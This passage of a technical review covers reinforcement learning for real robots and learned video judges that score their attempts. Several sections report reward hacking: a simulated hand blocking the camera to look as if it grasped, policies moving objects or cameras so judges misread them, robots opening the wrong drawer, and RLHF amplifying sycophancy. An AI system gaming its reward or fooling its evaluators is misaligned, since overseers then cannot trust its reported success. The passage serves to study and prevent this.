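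A robot can learn to do a task neatly if neatness counts towards success. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues labelled a folded T-shirt a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. They laid the shirt out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this standard 97% of the time.

### RL Token: practising only the hard part

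Each round of RECAP retrains a model with billions of parameters, which took about 200 hours of high-end graphics-processor time on average. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) freeze the large model after briefly adapting it to the task, then train only small networks alongside it.

An added network compresses the large model's internal description of the scene into one short list of numbers, the *RL token*. It learns to keep enough information for another network to reconstruct the original description. A small policy network then receives the token, readings from the arm's joints and the movement that the large model proposes for the next fifth of a second, and it outputs an adjusted movement. Training increases

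$$Q(x,a)-\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where Q is a learned estimate of the reward that will follow movement a in situation x, and ã is the large model's proposal. The second term penalises large departures from the proposal. The small network could satisfy that term by copying the proposal exactly, so training hides the proposal from it half of the time.

The robot also practices only the part of the task that needs the most precision. Driving in a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger or an Ethernet cable each take the robot between 30 seconds and two minutes from start to finish. The large model handles the easy stages, such as picking up the screwdriver. A human operator decides when to hand control to the small network, usually for the last 5 to 20 seconds, and can take over by remote control at any time. The reward is 1 if the operator signals success and 0 otherwise.

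Xu and colleagues ran 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets. In the part of the screw task that the small network practised, success rose from 20% to 65%. The large model was already reliable with the Ethernet cable and the charger, but training cut the time for the difficult part to about a third. Full attempts from the robot's home position succeeded less often, because errors in the earlier stages carried over.

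The small networks choose ten steps of movement at a time, which helps them learn from the single reward at the end because fewer decisions lead up to it. At 50 steps a second, a 20-second insertion contains 1,000 steps but only 100 decisions. Two competing methods that chose every step separately failed to learn the Ethernet task.

Half of the trained policy's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The original model tended to approach the port, back off and try again. The trained policy went straight in. If the plug caught, the policy kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it slid into place, a method no demonstrator had shown it.

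This is a real improvement in skill, since the cable does end up in the port. But the reward doesn't measure how hard the robot presses. An operator who saw the plug go in would signal success even if the arm had strained the port, unless the damage was visible. The reward does favor speed indirectly, because it is discounted over time.

### EXPO-FT: replacing the operator's verdict with a rule

In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) replace human labels during training with rules that detect success. They wrote one rule for each of eight tasks, based mostly on pixel colours in the camera images and the gripper's position. The rules identify success with more than 95% accuracy. The third column lists some things that each rule does not check.

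| Task | The reward is 1 when | Not checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a cube | the gripper is above a set height and only partly closed | whether the object in the gripper is the cube |
| Hang a light bulb on a nail | the bulb is above a set height and the gripper is open | whether the nail is what holds the bulb up |
| Plug in the string of lights | the lights turn on | the force on the plug |
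| Put a flower in a bottle | the gripper is in the target area and no camera sees the stem below the bottle's mouth | whether the stem is bent |
| Scoop candies into a container | the raised scoop holds candies and then empties over the container | small spills |
| Pot the black ball at pool | the black ball is in a pocket, the white ball is not, and the cue never touched the black ball | how hard the robot hit the white ball |

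The remaining tasks were hanging a second bulb and flipping a 3D-printed fried egg.

Training starts with 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, which bring the pretrained model to a success rate of roughly 40% or more. The robot then practises. At each decision, the model generates eight short movement sequences, and a small network makes a slightly edited copy of each. The robot carries out whichever of the 16 has the highest predicted reward. A person can correct the robot with a hand controller. These corrections are frequent at first and eventually stop.

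After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data per task, the robot succeeded in all 30 tests on each of the eight tasks. Imitating the demonstrations alone had averaged 20.5 out of 30. A person judged success in these tests, which is a stronger check than the detectors used in training. A policy that had learned to fool the cube detector by gripping something else would have failed. Starting from competent behaviour and correcting early mistakes probably helped the robot avoid such tricks, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

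The 19.1 minutes don't include the demonstrations or the time people spent resetting the tasks. Some resets were automatic. For example, the robot dropped the plug in a random place by itself. A person stepped in on the egg task only when the egg fell out of the pan, but had to reset the pool table after every shot. The tasks are also short. Dong and colleagues trained and scored the two bulbs and the plug as separate tasks, so the perfect scores don't show that the robot can string up the lights from start to finish.

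### How much do human corrections contribute?

When an expert takes over during practice, the robot receives a new demonstration of the situation it was handling badly. Some of the reported improvement in these systems may therefore come from better demonstrations rather than from the reward.

In *IG-RFT*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four long tasks and tested each policy 20 times per task.

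| Success rate | Packing a parcel | Bagging fruit | Stacking blocks | Shelving drinks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 15% | 30% | 25% | 5% | 18.8% |
| Standard offline reinforcement learning | 35% | 55% | 45% | 25% | 40.0% |
| Full IG-RFT system | 85% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 85.0% |

The two comparison methods used 100 demonstrations per task. The full system used 60, followed by 40 attempts on the robot during which a person could take over. Su and colleagues' offline stage also reached only 40.0% on average, and the rise to 85.0% came during those 40 attempts. Going straight from imitation to supervised practice, without the offline stage, gave 63.8%. The offline training was useful, but most of the gain came once a person was correcting the robot. The experiment can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the reward, because it didn't include a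 version that imitated the corrections without using the reward.

Dong and colleagues did include such a version. Across their eight tasks, imitating the corrections averaged 22.1 out of 30, barely better than imitating the original demonstrations, and it lowered the pool shot score from 23 to 14. On the two tasks where they removed the corrections and kept the reward, the robot still reached 30 out of 30 but needed more practice. Amin and colleagues likewise found that RECAP did worse on laundry without the robot's own attempts. This evidence suggests that corrections mainly save time, while reward makes robots highly reliable on short tasks. Corrections could matter more on tasks as long as Su and colleagues', since a robot without them might rarely get far enough to earn any reward.

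Su and colleagues also draw their reward from an unusual source, a vision-language model that marks when each subtask ends in the recorded demonstrations. A formula then spreads a total reward of 1 over a successful attempt, mostly around the moments when subtasks finish. On the parcel and drinks tasks, removing this subtask reward lowered the success rate by an average of 27.5 percentage points. The formula depends on whether the attempt succeeded, but Su and colleagues don't specify who or what decides that during practice.

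They describe the subtask part of the reward as potential-based and say that it prevents reward hacking. But their potential depends on the fraction of the attempt that has elapsed, not on the state of the objects, and nobody can calculate that fraction until the attempt is over. The guarantee for potential-based bonuses doesn't obviously extend to that case. The total reward is also 1 for every success, so a robot that knocks the drinks against the shelf before placing them scores the same as one that places them gently.

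The system also varies how much the robot experiments, adding more randomness to its movements while the arms travel freely and less while they handle something. Without this adjustment, the robot tended to jitter as it folded the parcel's flaps, and success on the same two tasks fell by 15 points.

### What can these robots do reliably now?

Amin and colleagues report the longest runs covered here. Their robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a real factory. A robot can run continuously even if some of its attempts fail. If it does a five-minute job with 90% success, it fails about once an hour, so someone has to be nearby or the failures have to do little harm.

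For tasks that take seconds, Dong and colleagues' results are the strongest. Thirty successes in a row on a task make a failure rate much above 10% unlikely, but a policy that fails 2% of the time would pass the same test more than half the time. A factory that repeats the movement thousands of times a day would need a much longer test.

Companies have begun to report results from production work. The robot maker Humanoid reports in *KinetIQ Ascend* that reinforcement learning on a real two-armed humanoid raised throughput by 42% on a job picking steel bearing rings out of a bin and placing them on a conveyor. It says success rates on the physical robot are still climbing towards the 100% reached in simulation. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company behind RECAP and RL Token, opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its latest models to their own robots.

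These results all come from robots that practised the job they were tested on. Amin and colleagues collected RECAP's practice data in the same setting where they tested the robot, and moving the robot to a different job requires new demonstrations, attempts and labels. They list the need for people to supply rewards and corrections as a limitation of their system. Xu and colleagues list the same limitation for theirs, and suggest that learned reward models could take over part of that work.

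## Can a model that watches the robot decide whether it succeeded?

Most of the physical robots described above relied on a person to label each attempt, and Dong and colleagues' automatic checks needed a separate rule for every task. A more general solution would be a model that reads the instruction, watches video of the attempt and returns a score. An engineer could then set up the reward for a new task by writing a one-sentence instruction.

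Researchers released several such judges in 2025 and 2026, and robots have learned real tasks from them. The judges are still less reliable than a person, and a policy in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train simulated robots to do things for which a reward is hard to write, such as a backflip. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person can score, so they used people's comparisons to train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer.

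The person saw two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. The reward model gave every moment in a clip a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusted the reward model until these probabilities fitted the person's choices, while the policy practised to earn more of the predicted reward. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience.

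The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators saw only the video and preferred these clips, and the reward model learned their preference. In this case, OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

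If a reward depends on how an attempt looks, a policy can earn it by making the attempt look successful. The white lines helped because they added the missing information to the picture. Replacing the person with a model doesn't solve this problem, and the model may also misread pictures that a person would understand.

Christiano and colleagues found a second problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the early comparisons did not cover, where the reward model's predictions can be badly wrong. The researchers therefore collected new comparisons throughout training. The newer models that judge robot video usually stay fixed while the robot practises, so they must learn to recognise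 failure beforehand.

### Four kinds of judge

Four recent judges show the main designs: *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, a different Lee from the one behind Reward Design Agent); VLAC, from *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025); *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026); and *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026). Each is a pretrained image-and-text model that its developers trained further on robot videos.

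| Judge | Input, besides the instruction | Output | Source of failed attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward | video of the whole attempt | one score from 1 to 5 | real failures, shortened successes, successes with a changed instruction |
| VLAC | two images | how much closer the second is to the goal | image pairs in reverse order, mismatched instructions |
| Robometer | video so far | progress and success at each frame | real and simulated failures, rewound videos, videos of other tasks |
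| SOLE-R1 | first image, recent images, its last estimate | written reasoning, then progress from −100 to 100 | simulated demonstrations disturbed by random actions, partly reversed real videos |

The last column matters because most large collections of robot video consist of successful demonstrations. A judge trained only on successes has no examples from which to learn when to give a low score.

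Lee and colleagues created artificial failures by changing the instructions paired with videos of successful attempts. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows no success if the instruction is to clean the pot, and partial progress if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction. They used language models to write the new instructions and a further check to remove doubtful examples. Adding real attempts that people had scored brought the total to about 45,000 training examples. Training their smaller model without the artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

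In a simulation test, robots learned much faster from a judge trained to predict progress than from one trained to predict only success or failure. Continuous and five-level progress scores worked about equally well, so the researchers chose five levels, which people can label more consistently.

VLAC compares two moments of one attempt. For images at times i and i + Δt in a successful video of length T, Zhai and colleagues set the correct answer to

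$$c=\frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

For images taken 4 and 7 seconds into a 10-second video, the answer is 3/6, meaning the robot has done half of what remained at the 4-second mark. The answer is negative if the images are in reverse order and zero if the instruction belongs to a different video. These answers don't require a record of the robot's movements, so Zhai and colleagues could train on more than 3,000 hours of video of people as well as about 1,200 hours of robot data.

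Since VLAC's reward can be negative, a robot that opens a drawer and closes it again should get no net reward. Potential-based bonuses guarantee this by construction, but with VLAC it depends on the judge scoring opening and closing consistently. Schroeder and colleagues instead give the robot a reward equal to its estimated progress at every step. They also tried potential-based shaping and found that the simpler reward was enough. However, the simpler reward lets a robot keep collecting reward by staying close to the goal without reaching it.

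Robometer addresses the difficulty of labelling failures. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and knocks it over, the percentage of the task completed is hard to judge, but the attempt is clearly worse than a success. Liang and colleagues therefore trained the model both to predict the progress at each frame of a successful video and to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. The comparisons let them train on failures without assigning percentages. Their dataset contains more than a million attempts from 21 types of robot. They show the model the same number of frames from each video so that it can't use length as a clue to quality.

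SOLE-R1 writes a short explanation of what has changed since the last image and what remains to be done, then gives a score. To produce failures, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations, and in some of these the robot then recovered. The simulator supplied the correct progress, based on the distances from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal. The model first learned to imitate the explanations and scores. It was then trained with GRPO, with a higher reward the closer its score was to the correct one.

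#### Time as a stand-in for progress

For real videos, VLAC, Robometer and SOLE-R1 all learn to estimate progress largely from elapsed time. A frame halfway through a successful demonstration is labeled roughly half done. These labels take almost no work to produce, but time is only a proxy for progress. If a demonstrator spends six seconds reaching for a cup and four seconds putting it on the shelf, the task is labeled 60% complete before the hand has touched the cup.

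In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that real progress can jump when a robot completes a subgoal and stall during careful alignment. They also note that the same image can mean different things at different points in a long task. When a robot has to move several objects, its first and second grasps may look nearly identical, so a judge that sees only the last few images can't tell how much of the job is done.

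### How accurate are the scores on recorded attempts?

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with scores that people had checked. They tested 22 models on it, including two of their own, and measured how far each model's scores were, on average, from the correct ones.

| Model | Average error, in points on the 1–5 scale |
| --- | --- |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 |
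| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |

No model did well everywhere. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest error of all, 0.40 points, on one laboratory's recordings, but its error was 1.49 on recordings of robots moving objects without grasping them. The larger RoboReward model came first overall, but its error was 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh. The general models tested date from 2025, so current ones may score better.

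An average error also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the model makes. Scoring a perfect attempt 4 instead of 5 slows the robot's learning a little, but if the robot gets a 5 for picking up the wrong object, it learns to do so again.

Another common test checks whether a judge's scores rise steadily during a successful video. It is easy to run because it needs only the order of the frames as labels, but it can miss the ability that matters most for training, which is telling better attempts from worse ones. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer and tested each in two ways on videos from new settings. The first test measured the correlation between score and time in successful videos. The second measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

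| Training | Scores rise during successes | Attempts in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The three versions perform almost the same on the first test, but on the second, a ranking test, the full version does about twice as well as the one trained on progress labels alone. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the ranking test. A judge can evidently learn that robot videos tend to end in success without learning to recognise failures.

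### Do robots learn from these scores?

Lee and colleagues also used their larger judge to train a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. They ran the same training with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and, separately, with a person marking each attempt as a success or failure. The table gives success rates over 20 tests.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
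| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The judge was good enough to train the robot on both tasks, though the person was better. With so few tests, luck could explain part of the gap between 10 and 15 successes on the monkey task, but it can't easily explain the gap between 2 and 10.

In this experiment, the judge with the smaller error on recorded video also trained the better robot. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's final performance. Most of those reward models were the same model at different stages of training, so the link may be weaker between judges of different designs.

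*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs by using each to train the same policy in a simulator. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6% to 57.4% with Robometer and 58.9% with the paper's own judge, but fell to 53.4% with a RoboReward model. The simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7%, so even a perfect judge could add only about five points here. Each result comes from a single training run and varied by one to three points between tests, so RoboReward may not have harmed the policy, but it didn't visibly help. Wu and colleagues also asked for a new score every ten steps, whereas RoboReward was trained to score finished attempts.

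The paper's own judge shows how loosely a model's accuracy on recorded images can be connected to its usefulness as a reward. The judge named the exact level of progress in 13.9% of the images, barely more than the 13.1% for the general model it was built from, though its average error was about a fifth smaller. The policy trained with the general model as its reward ended at 54.4%, more than four points below the one trained with the judge.

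A poor judge can also make a robot worse. In another experiment on real robots, Wu and colleagues had a judge score 60 attempts at each task, then trained the policy to imitate the ones it scored highest. Success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 60 to 11 with the general model as the judge, but rose to 37 with their specialised judge. For pulling a tissue from a box, both judges raised success from 5 out of 60 to more than 50, and the general model did slightly better.

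Liang and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot arm and let the judge decide when each attempt was finished. On a simple task, the policy started with a 20% success rate. Training with Robometer as the judge raised this to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often ignored part of the instruction and gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. On a two-stage task, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward was again being used for something it had not been trained to do, since it had to score unfinished attempts.

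Zhai and colleagues also used VLAC to train real robots on four tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat. They report that success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. But they measured success over only ten attempts at a time and did not train the same policy with a different reward. The result shows that a robot can learn from VLAC's scores, but not how much better or worse it would learn from a person's labels.

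### When the robot starts from nothing

All of these robots could already do part of their task. Schroeder and colleagues set a harder test with 40 tasks, most in four simulators and six on a real robot. The policy began with random movements and had no demonstrations, so it could learn only from the judge's scores. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, it reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks that SOLE-R1 had not seen in training. With GPT-5 it did so on 7, and with Gemini on 5. With Robometer or RoboReward, it almost never succeeded outside one of the simulators.

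Robometer's failure here is consistent with its 85% on Liang and colleagues' robot. A policy that already succeeds one time in five mostly needs its judge to tell good attempts from bad ones, whereas one that starts from random movements needs sensible scores for thousands of situations that look nothing like a demonstration. It also has many more chances to stumble on something the judge scores wrongly.

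To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared each judge's estimates of progress with the robot's actual progress. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, the usual failure was reward hacking, with high estimated progress and almost no real success. As with the hand in front of the camera, policies learned to move objects, or the camera on the robot's wrist, into positions that the judge misread. If the gripper blocked the view of an object, the judge might score the object as lifted, and if the gripper was close to the object, the judge might score a grasp.

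SOLE-R1 more often failed because its scores stayed too low to give the robot enough reward to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. The judge reported a success that hadn't happened in 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34% of its failures, was missing a brief event such as the first contact or the release of a latch. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were divided among all the judges.

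When SOLE-R1 was retrained without the written reasoning, its scores became flatter and noisier, and robots learned less. When it was retrained without the attempts disturbed by random actions, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the training data still included reversed videos. Reversed videos are thus a poor substitute for real failures, probably because they contain only scenes from a successful attempt and so never show, for example, a gripper closing on air next to a cup.

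In most of these comparisons, the best automatic judge was one the testers had built. Wu and colleagues built neither Robometer nor RoboReward, so their result ranking Robometer higher is somewhat more independent, but the difference between the two was small. Schroeder and colleagues themselves warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar situations, and that it cannot replace a robot's safety mechanisms.

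Better training cannot supply information that the camera doesn't record. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot directly measure contact forces or how secure a grasp is, and may miss failures involving either until they become visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining video with force and touch sensors. That would supply some of the missing information, but it would also make the judge harder to move from one robot to another, since almost every robot has a camera and far fewer have touch sensors.

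## When does training on an imperfect reward teach the wrong thing?

Engineers usually check a learned reward by testing whether it separates recorded successes from recorded failures, and by watching whether the robot succeeds more often as it trains. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards that passed both checks while the robots learned to open the wrong drawer. A short calculation explains why and also predicted the results of several later training runs.

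### The wrong drawer

A simulated robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a *wrong-drawer failure* if it does not succeed and the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Luo and colleagues read both distances from the simulator, so their measurements did not depend on the reward model, which received only camera images.

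After learning to imitate demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 88 of 512 test attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 72 and failed in some other way in 352, mostly without getting far. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the attempt had succeeded. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Both kinds of run used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts.

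The table gives the change in each outcome, in percentage points, on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of three to five points, but the difference between the rewards is consistent. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in every Robometer run and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the completion runs. Luo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward and found the same pattern. It also held when they replaced the 20 mm cut-off with every other value they tried between 5 and 40 mm.

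They then ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a physical arm, without further training, for 120 attempts per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts. This rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion signal, a gap of 14.2 points that could plausibly be as small as 4 or as large as 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal.

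In simulation, training with Robometer raised the policy's success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 14.1% to 25.0%. Whether the policy improved overall depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. If it does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the net score fell from 3.1 to 2.4 points per hundred attempts. Training with the completion signal raised the net score to 15.4, with a success rate of 31.1% and a wrong-drawer rate of 15.7%.

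### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common measure of a judge's accuracy is the *AUROC*, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared with the wrong-drawer failures alone.

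The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is. Wrong-drawer failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, and against the other 83% Robometer had an AUROC of .914:

$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. So a test set made mostly of easy failures, such as an arm that never reaches the cabinet, shows little about how well a reward model scores the failures that training is likely to reinforce.

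To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell close to zero, so Robometer did use the instruction to recognise the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75, while those that had opened the top one averaged .60. Robometer's scores evidently reflected whether the arm had opened a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer in the instruction. RoboReward had the same weakness.

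### Why success and failure grew together

Robometer gave successes an average score of .64 and wrong-drawer failures .61. Both were far above the average of .32 for all attempts, which affected training more than the small difference between them.

The standard way to analyse this assumes that training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty. Let π₀ be the starting policy, π the trained one and R(τ) the reward for attempt τ. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

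$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

Now define a policy that takes each attempt's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\right]$$

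Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy that training could produce. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π_β, so π_β is the best possible policy under the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase the reward.

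To find out what happens to a whole category of attempts c, such as wrong-drawer failures, add up the probabilities of the attempts in it. If p₀(c) is the category's starting share, its new share is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}]}\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar R_c-\bar R}{\beta}\right]$$

where R̄_c is the category's average reward and R̄ the average over all attempts. The approximation holds under weak optimisation, when β is large, because exp(R/β) is then close to 1 + R/β. In that case a category grows exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Whether successes score higher still makes no difference to the direction of the change.

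#### An example with the drawer's numbers

The averages that Luo and colleagues report imply a score of about 0.18 for the other failures. For simplicity, suppose that every attempt gets its category's average score, and let β be 0.5.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
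| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while other failures become less common. The real Robometer runs ended at about 27%, 25% and 48%, which is close, but β = 0.5 is an arbitrary choice and a different value would have matched less well. Real scores also vary within each category. The real runs limited how far each update could move the policy but had no stated penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the formula describes them only approximately.

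Luo and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation. They reweighted the 512 actual attempts by their scores, choosing β so that the average reward rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. For the completion signal, the calculation predicted a small fall in wrong-drawer failures, but they rose slightly. Reweighting only changes how often the policy does things it already did, so it can't account for new behaviour that training may produce.

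A second experiment shows directly that most of the new wrong-drawer failures replaced other failures, not successes. It used another drawer layout and a policy that had already had some training on learned rewards. From the same starting conditions, 189 attempts changed from other failures to wrong-drawer failures after training with Robometer, while only 45 changed from successes to wrong-drawer failures. Another 50 changed from wrong-drawer failures to successes, and 302 changed from other failures to successes.

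#### Optimising harder

In the simplified example, successes eventually displace wrong-drawer attempts, but only after a great deal of optimisation. With β = 0.1, 61% of attempts succeed, 37% open the wrong drawer and 2% fail in other ways. With β = 0.02, 85% succeed, 15% open the wrong drawer and almost none fail in other ways, so the wrong drawer is still slightly more common than before training. The .03 by which successes outscore wrong-drawer attempts has little effect until the low-scoring failures have nearly disappeared.

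With real scores, strong optimisation can end much worse, because the result then depends on which attempts score highest. In the experiment with the second layout, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest. Luo and colleagues also trained a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, from which a frozen network generated the movements. In one such run with GRPO, Robometer's average score rose from .30 to .79, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Watching the success rate, the second of the usual checks, would have caught the problem here.

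#### The same rule in language models

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derived the same condition for language models that learn from human preferences. Under weak optimisation, training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

They also showed that the change depends on how often the starting model already behaves this way. If a behaviour has a starting share p, and its average reward exceeds that of all other behaviour by D, weak optimisation changes its share by about

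$$\Delta p\approx\frac{p(1-p)\,D}{\beta}$$

A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts therefore grows about twelve times more slowly at first than one that appears in 14%, for the same D and β. This is one reason to start from good demonstrations. If the arm almost never reaches for the wrong drawer, a flawed reward has little to amplify. But a rare behaviour with an extremely high reward can still take over under strong optimisation.

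### Predicting the effect before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whether it was the correct cube or the decoy.

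A policy that chooses by position can't stack the decoy more often without stacking the target less often, so the decoy's score should be compared with the target's rather than with the overall average. Luo and colleagues used this comparison to predict what would happen in three arrangements before training on each.

| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before training | After |
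| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target in the first position, near-red decoy | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the second position, near-red decoy | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in the first position, near-red and blue decoys in different attempts | no increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training on the true outcome left no decoy stacks in any arrangement, so Robometer's scores caused the 69%, not the difficulty of the task. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer's scores raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model can be safe or harmful for almost the same task, depending on where the objects are.

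The tests also show that the prediction depends heavily on choosing the right comparison. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored .52 on average before training, above the average of .34 for all attempts but below the .73 for target stacks. Someone who compared them with all attempts would have predicted an increase, but decoy stacks disappeared. In the third arrangement, Luo and colleagues had to recognise that the policy made a single choice of position for both colours of decoy. Applying the rule to each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red decoy.

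They turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they compete with.

The check was right in all nine sets of training runs where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It can also use video from a physical robot if a person labels the outcomes. On the recordings from the real arm, Robometer scored the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures .59 on average, compared with .10 for all attempts.

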